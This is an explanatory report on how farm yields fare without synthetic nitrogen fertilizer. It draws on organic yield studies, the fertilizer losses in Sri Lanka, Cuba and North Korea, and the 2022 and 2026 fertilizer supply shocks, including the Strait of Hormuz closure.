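Organic rules ban synthetic fertilizer but let farmers use other sources of nitrogen, so organic yields are a better guide than an unfertilized strip to how much farms could grow without synthetic fertilizer. Researchers have pooled hundreds of comparisons between organic and conventional yields in meta-analyses. *Commercial Crop Yields Reveal Strengths and Weaknesses for Organic Agriculture*, a study of American farms, notes that recent meta-analyses put organic yields 19 to 25 percent lower on average across all crops. *DOES SIZE MATTER?*, a critical review of such work, describes an analysis by Seufert and colleagues, who drew 316 comparisons from 66 studies and found organic yields 5 to 34 percent lower, depending on the farming system and the site.

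For cereals alone, *One dataset, four meta-analyses* estimates a gap of about 27 percent from 318 comparisons. It uses the data mainly to demonstrate a statistical method and does not present its model as the best one. Still, a larger gap for cereals makes sense because they need a lot of nitrogen and, unlike legumes, get little of it from the air.

Organic rules ban synthetic pesticides as well as synthetic fertilizer, so weeds, insects and disease account for part of the yield gap. A country that lost only its fertilizer might therefore do somewhat better than organic farms. But its harvests could become less reliable. *A global meta-analysis of yield stability in organic and conservation agriculture* finds that organic yields vary from year to year by about the same number of tonnes as conventional ones, which is a larger share of a smaller crop. More fertilization and green manure (plants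 that farmers grow to plough into the soil) help narrow this difference.

Organic farming is also practiced today, by 4.8 million producers worldwide according to FiBL (2026), a Swiss research institute for organic agriculture. *The World of Organic Agriculture* (FiBL & IFOAM – Organics International, 2026), the yearbook FiBL publishes with the international organic movement, puts organic land at 98.9 million hectares in 2024, or 2.1 percent of all farmland, up from 15 million hectares in 2000. More than half of that land is in Australia, where most of it is used for grazing. In the rest of the world, only about 1 percent of farmland is organic, though the share is 27 percent in Austria and 23 percent in Uruguay.

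Most conventional farmers would have a lot to learn about managing legumes and manure, but they could learn from the millions of farmers who already work without synthetic nitrogen.

### When every farm needs organic nitrogen

Without synthetic nitrogen, the world would lose more than a fifth to a quarter of its crops unless all farms could obtain as much nitrogen as organic farms, a small minority, do now.

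The Broadbalk strip that receives farmyard manure and no other fertilizer yielded 5.6 tonnes of wheat per hectare between 2013 and 2018, nearly as much as the strip given 144 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen. But Rothamsted spreads 35 tonnes of manure per hectare there every year, containing about 249 kilograms of nitrogen. Einarsson's example farm, with a fifth of its land in legumes, gains only about 30 kilograms of new nitrogen per hectare. Supplying one hectare with as much nitrogen as the Broadbalk manure contains would take all the new nitrogen from about eight hectares of such a farm, even if none were lost. A farm can bring in nitrogen from its neighbours' land through feed and manure, but not every farm can do so at once. Some of the manure that organic farms use today also contains nitrogen from synthetic fertilizer.

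Even plots that receive no fertilizer get some nitrogen from their surroundings. Poulton and colleagues report that the air deposited about 10 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year at Rothamsted in the 1880s, about 45 in the 1980s and about 10 again today. Much of the nitrogen that the air deposits on fields is ammonia that escaped from other farms. Small plots also cannot show how pests, or the insects that eat them, would spread if a whole region changed its methods.

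Comparisons of single crops also leave out the land needed to grow nitrogen-fixing plants. *Strategies for feeding the world more sustainably with organic agriculture*, which models a worldwide conversion, assumes that legumes take up 20 percent of crop rotations. If a grain farm planted a fifth of its land with clover, ploughed the clover in, and harvested 27 percent less grain per hectare from the rest, its total grain harvest would fall by 42 percent (0.80 × 0.73 = 0.58). Growing beans or peas instead of clover would provide food from that fifth of the land, but harvesting them would remove much of the nitrogen.

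## Countries that lost their fertilizer: Sri Lanka, Cuba and North Korea

Three countries have lost much of their synthetic fertilizer at short notice since 1990. Sri Lanka's government banned imports in 2021, and Cuba and North Korea ran short after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Each case is a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can study by comparing the country with others that kept their fertilizer. Unlike a single organic farm, each country had to find nitrogen for all its fields at once.

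Harvests fell in all three countries. Sri Lanka provides the clearest evidence, because farmers planted almost the same area of rice as usual, with enough seed and fuel, and still harvested 39 percent less. The farmers needed more training and time, but the country also had too little organic nitrogen to replace the nitrogen it had been importing. Cuba and North Korea lost fuel and much else along with their fertilizer, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the lack of fertilizer caused.

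### Sri Lanka's import ban

Sri Lanka began subsidising fertilizer in 1962 to encourage farmers to switch to high-yielding rice. Yields rose, and by 2010 the country grew nearly all the rice it ate. In January 2020 the new president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, told parliament that he planned to move all farming to organic fertilizer within ten years, according to *The politics of glyphosate regulation*. On 22 April 2021 he announced an almost immediate ban on importing synthetic fertilizer and pesticides, which took legal effect on 6 May.

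The government said it was protecting public health. Many people in the north-central farming districts suffer from a chronic kidney disease of unknown cause, and some researchers suspected agrochemicals. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the studies and found none that justified a nationwide ban, although heavy fertilizer use had probably polluted groundwater with nitrate in some places.

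The government also needed to save money. Fertilizer imports cost about $400 million a year, and the country was running out of foreign currency because the pandemic had stopped tourism. Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu called saving money the main motive in *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems* (2021). They predicted in August 2021, before farmers had sown the main rice crop, that yields would fall and that the country would spend more on imported food.

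The government lifted the ban in late November 2021, after months of protests by farmers. Food prices were rising, and the main rice crop was short of nutrients. But fertilizer remained scarce. The world price of urea had more than tripled since the start of the year, and Sri Lanka had few dollars to buy it with. The price farmers paid for a 50-kilogram bag of urea rose from a subsidized 1,500 rupees to between 40,000 and 50,000, according to the *FAO/WFP Crop and Food Security Assessment Mission (CFSAM)* (2022), the report of a United Nations team that visited every district in June and July 2022. Several farmers told the team that they could apply only 10 to 20 percent of the nitrogen their crops needed that year.

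### Rice and tea after the ban

Sri Lankan farmers grow rice in two seasons. The main one, Maha, runs from September to March and normally provides 60 to 65 percent of the harvest. The smaller one, Yala, runs from April to September.

The 2021/22 Maha crop was the first main crop farmers sowed after the ban. They harvested 1.88 million tonnes of paddy, or unmilled rice, compared with 3.06 million the year before. The area hardly changed, at about 760,000 hectares. The average yield was 2.47 tonnes per hectare, the lowest since 1975/76.

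FAO and WFP expected the following Yala harvest to be 46 percent smaller than the year before, at 1.12 million tonnes. This was too pessimistic, since the official totals for the two seasons together in *Impact of fertiliser ban* (Dullewe, 2024) imply a Yala harvest of about 1.5 million tonnes. India had lent Sri Lanka money to buy urea, but a crop scientist said in *Sri Lanka faces looming food crisis with stunted rice crop* (Lincoln Daily News, 2022) that the urea came too late for many areas.

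| Maha and Yala seasons | Paddy harvest (million tonnes) | Compared with 2020/21 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 5.12 | −1% |
| 2020/21 | 5.15 | |
| 2021/22 | 3.39 | −34% |
| 2022/23 | 4.51 | −12% |

The loss was larger than experts had predicted. In 2021 The Sunday Times reported an estimate that rice yields would fall by 25 to 30 percent, based on an 11-year study by the Department of Agriculture. The pesticide ban may explain some of the difference, since weeds overran many rice fields.

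Sri Lanka made up part of the shortfall by importing rice. It imported 472,000 tonnes in the first half of 2022, including 45,000 tonnes of food aid, compared with no more than about 25,000 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2020. Drechsel and colleagues report that replacing the lost rice and animal feed cost more than the $400 million the country usually spent on fertilizer. Food prices in July 2022 were 91 percent higher than a year earlier, though the collapse of the rupee and high world prices accounted for much of the increase.

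Tea, the country's largest agricultural export, suffered less. Growers produced 18 percent less between November 2021 and February 2022 than a year earlier, according to the Bangkok Post (2022). Output in 2022 was 251.5 million kilograms, 16 percent less than in 2021 and the lowest in 26 years. Yet smallholders earned record amounts in the second half of 2022, according to a report to the Parliament of Sri Lanka. They received at least 250 rupees for a kilogram of green leaf, up from 80 to 90 in 2021. Buyers abroad paid for tea in dollars, which were now worth many more rupees.

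### Separating the ban from the currency crisis

Sri Lanka defaulted on its foreign debt in May 2022. Fuel, medicine and food were scarce that year, so the fertilizer ban cannot be blamed for every poor harvest or hungry household.

The Maha crop is a better test of losing fertilizer than the Yala crop because its harvest was nearly over by March 2022, when the severe fuel shortage began and the central bank devalued the rupee, which had been stable at around 200 to the dollar. FAO and WFP found that farmers had enough seed, fuel and machinery to sow and harvest the Maha crop. Floods and dry spells damaged it in some districts, but yields fell in almost every part of the country. The Yala crop also suffered from a lack of diesel for irrigation pumps.

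Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023), in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, estimated the effect of the ban by comparing imports of banned fertilizers with imports of goods that were not banned. Four months after the ban began, fertilizer imports had fallen by more than 99 percent relative to the other goods. To check whether the pandemic was responsible, they repeated the analysis as if the ban had started in March 2020. Fertilizer imports in that test rose, if anything, which suggests that the pandemic did not cause the later collapse.

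The researchers also estimated rice yields from 20 years of satellite images and weather records. Yields after the ban were 32 percent lower, and neither the weather nor a change in the planted area could explain the fall. The satellite estimates are not fully independent of the official figures, because the researchers trained their model on official yields. But they show that the drop was unusual for that year's weather.

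The evidence on exports is weaker. Ghose and colleagues found that firms selling the most fertilizer-intensive crops lost about a third of their exports relative to other agricultural exporters, but the two groups' exports had already moved differently before the ban. A later version of the study, summarised by VoxDev, accounts for the wider crisis of 2022 and puts the loss at 35 percent.

Ghose and colleagues estimated the cost to the whole country with an economic model in which fertilizer becomes as expensive as it was in 2022 and farmers use half as much of it. The average loss equals 1.5 percent of income, but farmers lose 4 to 8 percent, depending on where they live. The country spends $11.5 million less on imported fertilizer and earns $137.7 million less from agricultural exports. These estimates probably understate the damage in the worst season, because no crop's yield falls by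 more than 14.3 percent in the model.

Estimates of how much Sri Lanka's ban hurt farms differ. Niwarthana, Dissanayake and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Chemical Fertilizer Ban on the Paddy Sector*, found that national production and yields fell, but their comparison of matched farms showed no significant effect on yield or income. They attribute this mainly to the ban's quick reversal. Another possible reason is that a nationwide ban leaves few unaffected farms for comparison. A state research institute's survey of 11 rice-growing districts found an average yield loss of 53 percent, well above the official national figure of 36 percent.

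Sri Lanka's government would probably have bought less fertilizer even without the ban, because its average foreign reserves had fallen from $6.1 billion in 2020 to $3.3 billion in 2021. This affects how much blame the president deserves, but it matters less for measuring fallback capacity, because rice responds the same way to a lack of urea, whatever the cause.

During Sri Lanka's ban, farmers still had some old stocks and smuggled fertilizer, and their soil held nitrogen from earlier years, so their harvests don't show what they could grow with no synthetic nitrogen at all. Even so, they lost nearly as large a share of their yield as English wheat farmers who applied no nitrogen for one season. Each additional kilogram withheld reduces the harvest by more than the last, so a complete and lasting cut would probably have done more damage.

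### Was the change too sudden?

Defenders of organic farming argue that Sri Lanka's experience shows only what happens when a government acts without preparation. Land and Climate Review's *Why was organic policy blamed for Sri Lanka's financial crisis?* describes the ban as a rushed attempt to save money on imports. Thilak Kariyawasam, president of the Lanka Organic Agriculture Movement, said that soil needs two or three seasons to build up the microbes that organic farming relies on, and that farmers needed government support in the meantime, which they did not get.

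In July 2021 the research firm Verité surveyed 1,042 farmers across Sri Lanka by telephone. *Organic Fertiliser Transition in Sri Lanka* (Abeysinghe, Amarasekara and colleagues, 2021) reports that 64 percent supported a move to fully organic agriculture, but 78 percent of those supporters wanted more than a year to make the change. Half of all farmers surveyed expected to lose more than 40 percent of their next harvest. The average loss for rice turned out to be close to 40 percent.

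The survey also shows that many farmers lacked the skills to farm without synthetic fertilizer. About 35 percent thought they knew enough to do so, but only 20 percent said they also knew which organic fertilizers suited their crops and how to apply them. Most of the farmers who spoke to the United Nations team said that their training had consisted mainly of compost recipes and had not covered how to prepare the land or when to apply the compost.

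Better preparation would therefore have helped. To test whether it would have been enough, Drechsel and colleagues added up the nitrogen in all the organic material that Sri Lanka could use on its rice.

The first scenario resembles 2021. Farmers use the output of every compost plant, all the straw from their rice fields and the manure of all cattle and buffalo kept in stalls. In the second scenario, the country has until 2025 to prepare. It buys enough waste trucks and builds enough compost plants to compost 80 to 90 percent of its biodegradable waste. It also collects 95 percent of septic tank sludge and half the manure from animals that graze part of the time.

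Neither scenario provides enough nitrogen for rice, even though rice gets most of the material, and other crops need nitrogen too. The study's cost estimates imply that rice would be short of about 54,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year if the change were sudden and 32,000 if it were gradual. Imported urea had been supplying 65,500 tonnes, so the material could replace about a sixth of it in the sudden scenario and about half in the gradual one.

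These figures depend on some doubtful assumptions. The study leaves out nitrogen fixed by microbes in flooded rice fields, which under ideal conditions can supply more than 20 percent of the nitrogen in the grain. This makes the gap look larger than it is. The study also assumes that crops can use the nitrogen in compost as quickly as the nitrogen in urea, which makes the gap look smaller. It does not test how much legumes might help, but Drechsel and colleagues expect little from them because legumes take extra land and labour. Sri Lankan law also forbids farmers to grow other crops on most rice land.

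A farmer needs about 2.4 tonnes of good compost to supply as much nitrogen as two 50-kilogram bags of urea, and the compost takes up about 50 times the space. During Sri Lanka's ban, the share of rice farmers using organic fertilizer rose from 13 percent to 89 percent, but 95 percent of those who began making compost could not produce the recommended minimum of 5 tonnes per hectare. Most of them had evidently learned enough to start but then ran short of raw material and time.

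The government also tried to import organic fertilizer, but it rejected 99,000 tonnes of seaweed compost from China because of concerns about microbes. Drechsel and colleagues calculate that filling the remaining gap with this compost, even after a gradual transition, would have cost $159 million a year, compared with $114 million for all the urea that rice had needed.

Bhutan had much more time than Sri Lanka to move to fully organic farming, and more than 80 percent of its farms already worked without synthetic chemicals when it began. It still had not reached that goal after nearly 20 years, and it too ran short of organic fertilizer.

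The defence is therefore right about how Sri Lanka carried out the change, and a slower one would have lost less rice, but this does not show that the country could have kept its harvest. Many supporters had underestimated the task. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Overnight conversion to 'exclusively organic agriculture' in Sri Lanka* (2022), a critic of the policy observes that the public did not see the difference between growing a few plants at home and feeding a nation.

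### Cuba after the Soviet collapse

Before 1990, Cuba traded sugar to the Soviet bloc for food, oil and farm supplies. Sugarcane covered 30 percent of its farmland in 1989 and earned 75 percent of its export revenue, according to SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace*. The country imported 57 percent of its food, nearly half of its fertilizer and 82 percent of its pesticides.

This trade collapsed with the Soviet Union, and Cubans call the crisis that followed the Special Period. According to an anonymous online history by aiseed-dev, supplies of fertilizer and pesticides fell by 70 percent, and imports of oil and food each fell by half. These figures are rough. If Cuba had imported only half its fertilizer, a 70 percent fall would mean its own factories also cut production, presumably because they lacked fuel and raw materials.

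Food First's *Cultivating Havana* estimates that Cubans ate about 30 percent fewer calories in the early 1990s. The loss of food imports could explain nearly all of this drop, though writers often attribute it to the loss of fertilizer. If imports provided 57 percent of the country's food and then fell by half, Cubans would have lost about 28 percent of their food even if their own harvest had not changed. The calculation is approximate because the 57 percent may not refer to calories.

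Cuba's farms also produced less at first, with the vegetable harvest falling by 34 percent between 1989 and 1995. Farmers lacked fuel for their tractors, so they used oxen. The government broke up large state farms and promoted compost, manure and other local materials. Residents of Havana planted vacant land, and by 1994 the city had more than 8,000 farms and gardens.

Some crops recovered fully while others did not. SourceWatch's *Organic Agriculture in Cuba During the Special Period* compares later output with the level before the crisis:

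| Product | Output as a share of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Beans | 181% |
| Vegetables | 116% |
| Citrus fruit | 79% |
| Rice | 63% |
| Milk | 62% |
| Eggs | 61% |
| Other fruit | 51% |
| Beef | 48% |
| Poultry | 28% |

The pattern is roughly what a nitrogen shortage would produce. Beans get nitrogen from the air, and gardeners can concentrate a town's compost on a small area of vegetables, but rice needs a lot of nitrogen over a large area. However, other shortages had similar effects. Poultry farms had depended on imported feed, and farmers kept male cattle to pull ploughs instead of slaughtering them for beef.

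### How much food the organic farms replaced

Supporters of organic farming have long presented Cuba as proof that a country can feed itself without agrochemicals. Miguel Angel Salcines, who started an organic farm on the edge of Havana during the crisis, told FERN (2017) that the end of Soviet shipments made Cubans ask whether they needed all those chemicals. Official statistics missed much of what people grew in gardens and yards. Urban growers produced 800,000 tons of food in 1999 without synthetic fertilizer or pesticides.

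This was an achievement, but it provided few calories. Divided among about 11 million Cubans, 800,000 tons is roughly 200 grams per person a day. Fresh vegetables contain around 25 calories per 100 grams, so this would have supplied about 50 of the 2,100 daily calories that the USDA Economic Research Service uses as a minimum. Plantains or root crops would raise the figure, but city gardens mainly improved people's diets, and most of the calories still had to come from elsewhere.

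FERN estimated that imports made up 60 to 80 percent of the food Cubans ate in 2017, at a cost of about $2 billion a year. That share is at least as high as in 1989, although the two estimates may use different measures. By 2023 Cuba was importing almost all its basic foodstuffs, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Fertile Cuba relies on food imports as farmers lack seeds, fuel* (2023).

Cuban farmers had three decades to adapt after 1991. They also had enough land overall, because much of the former sugar land was available for other crops, and many of them learned organic methods. Still, in 2023 a farmer in Artemisa province told a newspaper that his land was "splendid" but that he could not farm it properly without fertilizer and seeds. The speaker of Cuba's parliament also attributed low yields to shortages of fuel, fertilizer and herbicides, according to The Brazilian Report.

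But politicians have good reason to blame shortages rather than their own policies, which may have done as much harm. The state controlled much of the land and supplied the farms, and American sanctions made trade difficult. Cuba's imports were high even when fertilizer was plentiful, so organic methods alone cannot explain them. Cuba's experience shows that organic farming can quickly provide more vegetables and beans, but not that it can supply an entire country's grain and animal products.

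### North Korea's famine

North Korea had less room to adapt. The division of the peninsula in 1945 left the best farmland in the south, and the North's growing season is short. The government responded with irrigation and large amounts of synthetic fertilizer, according to the Association for Asian Studies. Crossing Borders' *The North Korean Famine* quotes the former aid official Andrew Natsios, who wrote that foreign agronomists had never seen such excessive fertilizer use anywhere.

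North Korea made fertilizer in its own factories but relied on cheap fuel from the Soviet Union. When those supplies ended, fertilizer production "ground to a halt", according to Blakemore. Human Rights Watch says only that the energy shortage reduced the factories' output.

North Korea's harvest grew from 3.85 million tons in 1966 to 8.47 million in 1984, according to Facts and Details' *History of Agriculture in North Korea*. It fell steeply in the 1990s. Foreign aid then helped farmers bring more land into use, but production in the late 1990s recovered to only 4.62 million tons, 45 percent less than in 1984. The earlier figures may be too high, because the government boasted of self-sufficiency and had reason to exaggerate its harvests.

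If farmers really had been using far too much fertilizer, they could have lost some of it without losing much grain. The steep fall in the harvest suggests that either the fertilizer supply shrank drastically or other factors caused much of the decline.

North Korea's food shortage had many other causes. Floods in 1995 and 1996 destroyed more than 15 percent of the arable land, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea to suspend nuclear activity in exchange for food*, and drought followed. The United States Institute of Peace attributes 15 to 20 percent of the food deficit to natural disasters and the rest to collectivist farm policies. This estimate doesn't separate out the loss of Soviet fuel and fertilizer, so it can't be used to determine how much fertilizer mattered. Farmers had also planted too much maize and rice, which exhausted the soil, and had built poorly designed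 terraces on hillsides.

Government policy made the hunger worse. Most people in towns depended on state food rations, which fell from 700 grams of grain a day to 100 grams in 1997, according to Facts and Details' *Famine in North Korea in the Mid 1990s*. This 86 percent cut was much larger than the fall in harvests between 1984 and the late 1990s, partly because farm families eat from the harvest before the state collects the rest. But the government also stopped farmers from growing food to sell. The country's leader, Kim Jong Il, feared that private markets would encourage "egoism".

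Estimates of deaths range from about 240,000 to 3.5 million, in a population of around 22 million. Aid workers put the figure at almost two million. In 1999 a North Korean official released figures showing that deaths had risen by 37 percent between 1995 and 1998.

North Korean farmers had little spare land for legumes and less freedom than farmers elsewhere to change what they planted. They had several years to adjust as fertilizer supplies dwindled, but the extra time helped little when the state controlled both the farms and the food. The case shows how dangerous a fertilizer shortage can be for a country that cannot pay for imports, though we cannot tell from it how many people would have survived if fertilizer had been the only thing missing.

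### How the three countries coped

Lost skill does not appear to have been the main problem in any of the three countries. It mattered most in Sri Lanka, where few farmers knew how to grow modern rice with only organic fertilizer, but the country would have been short of nitrogen even if they all had. Cuban growers learned organic methods and still could not replace the staple foods. North Korea's farms lost their fertilizer because the factories no longer had the fuel to make it.

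In Sri Lanka, political support for the fertilizer ban collapsed first. The government gave in to farmers' protests roughly four months before they finished harvesting the crop in question. In Cuba, imported food, fuel and animal feed ran short at the same time, and supplies of meat and eggs fell most. In North Korea, the energy shortage shut down fertilizer production, and the ration system later failed.

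The losses fell unevenly among farmers and among the poor. Sri Lanka's government planned to pay 40 billion rupees to some 490,000 rice farmers for their losses, but farmers told the United Nations team in mid-2022 that they had received nothing. The team estimated that 6.3 million people, more than a quarter of the population, lacked secure access to food. Independent tea growers were getting record prices for their tea, but food insecurity was worst on the tea estates, where workers had to buy food and their wages had not kept up with its price.

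Sri Lanka slowly returned to synthetic fertilizer. Foreign donors paid for supplies that helped raise yields in the 2022/23 Maha season, according to the World Food Programme. Yields that season were still 17 percent below 2020/21, partly because farmers had lost their subsidy. By late 2024, agricultural researchers told Dullewe that yields were returning to normal. The Department of Agriculture now recommends using 70 percent synthetic and 30 percent organic fertilizer. Cuba's farmers, by contrast, kept many of their organic methods but were still short of fertilizer in 2023.

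All three countries also relied on food from abroad. Sri Lanka bought rice, Cuba spent billions of dollars on imports, and North Korea accepted aid, including 700,000 tons from the United States in 1999, according to Facts and Details' *North Korean Government, Food Aid and the Famine in the Mid 1990s*. Farmers elsewhere had grown much of that food with synthetic nitrogen. People in each country could therefore eat more than their own farms could produce after losing fertilizer, which would be impossible if the whole world lost its fertilizer at once.

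## The 2022 and 2026 fertilizer supply shocks

The world lost part of its synthetic fertilizer supply in 2022 and again in 2026, though it has never lost all of it at once. In 2022, war in Ukraine made natural gas too expensive for many European ammonia plants to keep running. In 2026, war in the Persian Gulf blocked exports from a region that had supplied about a third of the urea traded between countries.

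The price of urea nearly doubled within two months of the second shock. By August, though, urea cost about as much as before the war, and FAO expects the 2026 cereal harvest to be the second largest on record. Farmers had stocks, other countries exported more, and some growers switched to crops that need less nitrogen. Much of the effect of buying less fertilizer in 2026 will appear only in the 2027 crops.

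### High gas prices in 2022

Fertilizer was already expensive when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*, prices rose by more than 100 percent in 2021 and 55 percent in 2022, amid disruptions to supplies from Russia and Belarus. The war also drove up European gas prices, and companies idled ammonia plants there that could no longer cover their costs. Urea reached about $925 a tonne, according to Noria Research.

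Much of the world's fertilizer still reached buyers, and grain prices were high enough for many farmers to afford it. *The Iran war*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute, describes what farmers did in two large crop exporters. Brazilian farmers cut their nitrogen use per hectare by only 1.7 percent in 2022 but their phosphate use by 12.4 percent, since crops can often go a season with less phosphate. Argentine farmers used almost 4 percent more nitrogen that year, when wheat was near a record price, and 12 percent less in 2023, when wheat was cheaper.

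Weather had a much larger effect on the harvests. Good rain raised Brazil's yields. In Argentina, drought helped cut the maize harvest by 29 percent and the wheat and soybean harvests by 43 percent each. Soybeans are legumes and need little nitrogen fertilizer, so a shortage of it can hardly explain why they did as badly as wheat.

### The Strait of Hormuz from February to December 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by attacking merchant ships and declaring the Strait of Hormuz closed, and tanker traffic fell almost to zero. Qatar stopped making urea and ammonia after damage to its plants, and Iran halted ammonia production. In April the US Navy began a blockade of Iranian ports.

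The Strait of Hormuz partially reopened in June, but the reopening did not last and the strait was still closed in September, which is why accounts of its status differ. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war and the blockades. Iran announced a new closure three days later, although some ships continued to use a route near Oman, and the truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked several merchant ships. In August, Iran demanded compensation and an end to sanctions before it would reopen the strait, according to MarineLink's *Iran Ties Hormuz Reopening to US Concessions* (2026).

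Since then the strait has been only partly open. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports about 32 crossings a day with American naval help in late November, compared with an average of 138 a day in 2025. By then, attackers had struck 17 tankers that month. The strait was still severely restricted on 1 December, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*.

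The Middle East's fertilizer exports have recovered much less than its oil exports. By mid-October the region was exporting slightly more oil than before the war, partly through other routes. Its fertilizer exports, however, were down 70 percent (Rahman, 2026, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*).

### How much nitrogen was missing

The World Bank estimates that the Gulf accounts for nearly a quarter of the world's urea trade. *Global fertilizer markets move from supply shock to gradual rebalancing* (Milenkova, 2026) puts the share at 34 percent, and *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks* (Arita, Wang and Glauber) puts it at roughly 40 percent. Part of the difference may come from Iran, a large exporter whose sales are missing from many official statistics because of sanctions.

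A third of the trade is a much smaller share of world supply, because many countries make their own fertilizer. Arita and colleagues estimate that the closure blocked about 21 million tonnes of annual urea export capacity. Urea is 46 percent nitrogen, so the blocked capacity equals about 9.7 million tonnes of nitrogen, or 8 percent of the 118 million tonnes that farmers use each year.

The actual loss in the first months was smaller still. Many Gulf plants kept running at reduced rates and stored what they made, and some fertilizer left the region overland. IFPRI's *Iran war* estimates that the closure had held back 3.9 million tonnes of urea exports by mid-June. That is about 1.8 million tonnes of nitrogen, or 1.5 percent of a year's use. The total loss was somewhat larger because India and Bangladesh also cut production.

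World exports of nitrogen fertilizer fell by about 9 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to trade figures for 77 importing countries. The figures appear in *La crise mondiale des engrais s’aggrave avec les perturbations du trafic*, an article by the Iranian news agency ABNA, which attributes them to a food policy monitor. Saudi exports fell by 63 percent and Qatari exports by 37 percent, while China and the United States exported more. If world exports were normal in January and February, before the war, they must have fallen by 13 or 14 percent between March and June.

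### The price of urea

Urea cost about $470 a tonne in February and more than $850 in April, its highest price in four years. By June it had fallen to $453, according to World Trade Organization figures relayed by ABNA. The August average in AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026), a joint bulletin of ten international organisations, works out at about $424, 14 percent less than a year earlier. In November the price was about $435, according to a farmland investor's press release, *Hormus-Schock für Landwirte, Agrarflächen als Inflationsschutz* (Rüttgers, 2026). These prices come from different markets, so small differences between them mean little.

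Prices began to fall before the June memorandum. Farmers in the northern hemisphere had finished their spring applications, and at the end of May China announced that it would lift its ban on urea exports. The memorandum then led traders to expect Gulf supplies to return. When the memorandum failed, prices stayed low because China had raised its export quotas and more urea was coming from Russia, Nigeria and North Africa.

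But a low price does not prove that farmers had all the nitrogen they wanted. AMIS found that buyers outside India showed little interest during July and August, partly because of the season and partly because they were unsure what would happen next. Other nitrogen products stayed expensive. Ammonia cost 27 percent more in August than a year earlier, and European fertilizer makers faced rising gas prices. Fertilizing a hectare of French wheat cost more than twice as much as in 2019.

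### India's purchases and the countries most exposed

India buys almost a fifth of the world's urea imports. In April it bought a record amount in a single tender and paid nearly twice as much as two months earlier, according to AsiaOne. It bought another 1.7 million tonnes in August for about $390 a tonne, $55 less than in June.

The Indian government fixes what farmers pay for urea and covers the rest of the cost, so farmers did not pay the April price and had little reason to use less. Arita and colleagues explain that when India keeps buying during a shortage, countries without such subsidies must make most of the cuts. Brazil and much of Southeast Asia are in this position.

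Brazil imports almost all its fertilizer, and 28 percent of its imported nitrogen came from the Gulf in 2023, compared with 9 percent of Argentina's. East African farmers are more vulnerable because about a third of their fertilizer comes from the Gulf, transport is expensive, they have little fertilizer to spare, and their governments could not afford to cover a large price rise.

Farmers had less money for expensive fertilizer in April 2026 than in 2022. Wheat in Chicago cost roughly half as much as it had four years earlier. Grain prices rose steeply in August, which made fertilizer more affordable, but AMIS attributes the rise to attacks on Black Sea ports and poor weather for American maize.

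### Forecasts and outcomes

The chief executive of Yara, a Norwegian fertilizer company, warned that the disruption could mean up to ten billion fewer meals a week. That would be about 6 percent of the world's food if eight billion people eat three meals a day. Yara sells fertilizer and has an interest in governments treating the supply as urgent. But the International Chamber of Commerce also expected large losses, calculating that lower fertilizer use could reduce global yields by up to 10 percent, according to Rüttgers.

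IFPRI's economists expected limited effects on grain markets and food prices, mainly because grain was plentiful when the war began. Their forecast has been much closer so far. In December FAO put the 2026 cereal harvest at 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7 percent below the record set in 2025. Its late May estimate was 2,982 million, according to MercoPress' *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline* (2026), so the outlook improved slightly while the strait stayed mostly closed. Even if the fertilizer shortage had caused the entire decline, which is very unlikely, the loss would be less than a third of Yara's upper figure.

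Forecasts for individual crops differ more. The table compares expected output in 2026/27 with the previous season's, using figures that AMIS collected in August and early September from FAO, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the International Grains Council.

| Crop | FAO | USDA | International Grains Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | −3.8% | −2.9% | −3.3% |
| Maize | −0.8% | −2.0% | −3.0% |
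| Rice | −1.9% | −1.3% | −1.1% |
| Soybeans | +2.7% | +2.8% | +2.3% |

Output of the three cereals falls in every forecast, and output of soybeans, which need little or no nitrogen fertilizer, rises. A nitrogen shortage would produce this pattern, but some decline in cereals was likely anyway, because heat and drought damaged European maize and the 2025 cereal harvests were unusually good. By November FAO expected a larger fall in rice output, of 2.5 percent, and blamed both farmers' poor margins and El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall in many countries.

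Poor countries have not had a general harvest failure either. FAO expects cereal output in low-income countries that import food to be about 2 percent higher than in 2025, according to WAM's *Aggregate cereal production among LIFDCs forecast at 126.5 million tonnes in 2026* (2026). Most of the increase comes from a recovery in Asia, while output in the African countries is near average. Families can still go hungry, because the war also raised the cost of fuel, transport and food aid, and households in low-income countries spend around half their income on food.

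The economists did less well at predicting fertilizer prices. In May Arita and colleagues modelled a case in which Gulf trade recovered to half its normal level by August and urea still cost more at the end of the year than it had before the war. The strait stayed more restricted than that, but urea became cheaper sooner. Events were closer to another of their scenarios, in which China and other exporters lifted their restrictions and an extra 6.1 million tonnes reached the market. The World Bank's forecast that urea would cost nearly 60 percent more in 2026 than in 2025 also looks much too high.

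In September, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) concluded that nitrogen markets were returning to pre-war levels, but that phosphate was still scarce. The Gulf also supplies much of the world's sulphur, which phosphate producers need.

### What protected the 2026 harvest

When the war began, many northern farmers already had much of their fertilizer for the spring. Grain stocks were also large after the record harvests of 2025. FAO expects cereal stocks to grow by another 17.2 million tonnes by the end of the 2026/27 season, to about a third of a year's use, according to WAM's *Global cereal stocks forecast to rise by 17.2 million tonnes in 2027* (2026). This reserve is less useful than its size suggests because much of the increase is wheat that Russia and Ukraine cannot ship, and AMIS's figures imply that China holds nearly half the world's stocks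 of wheat, maize and rice.

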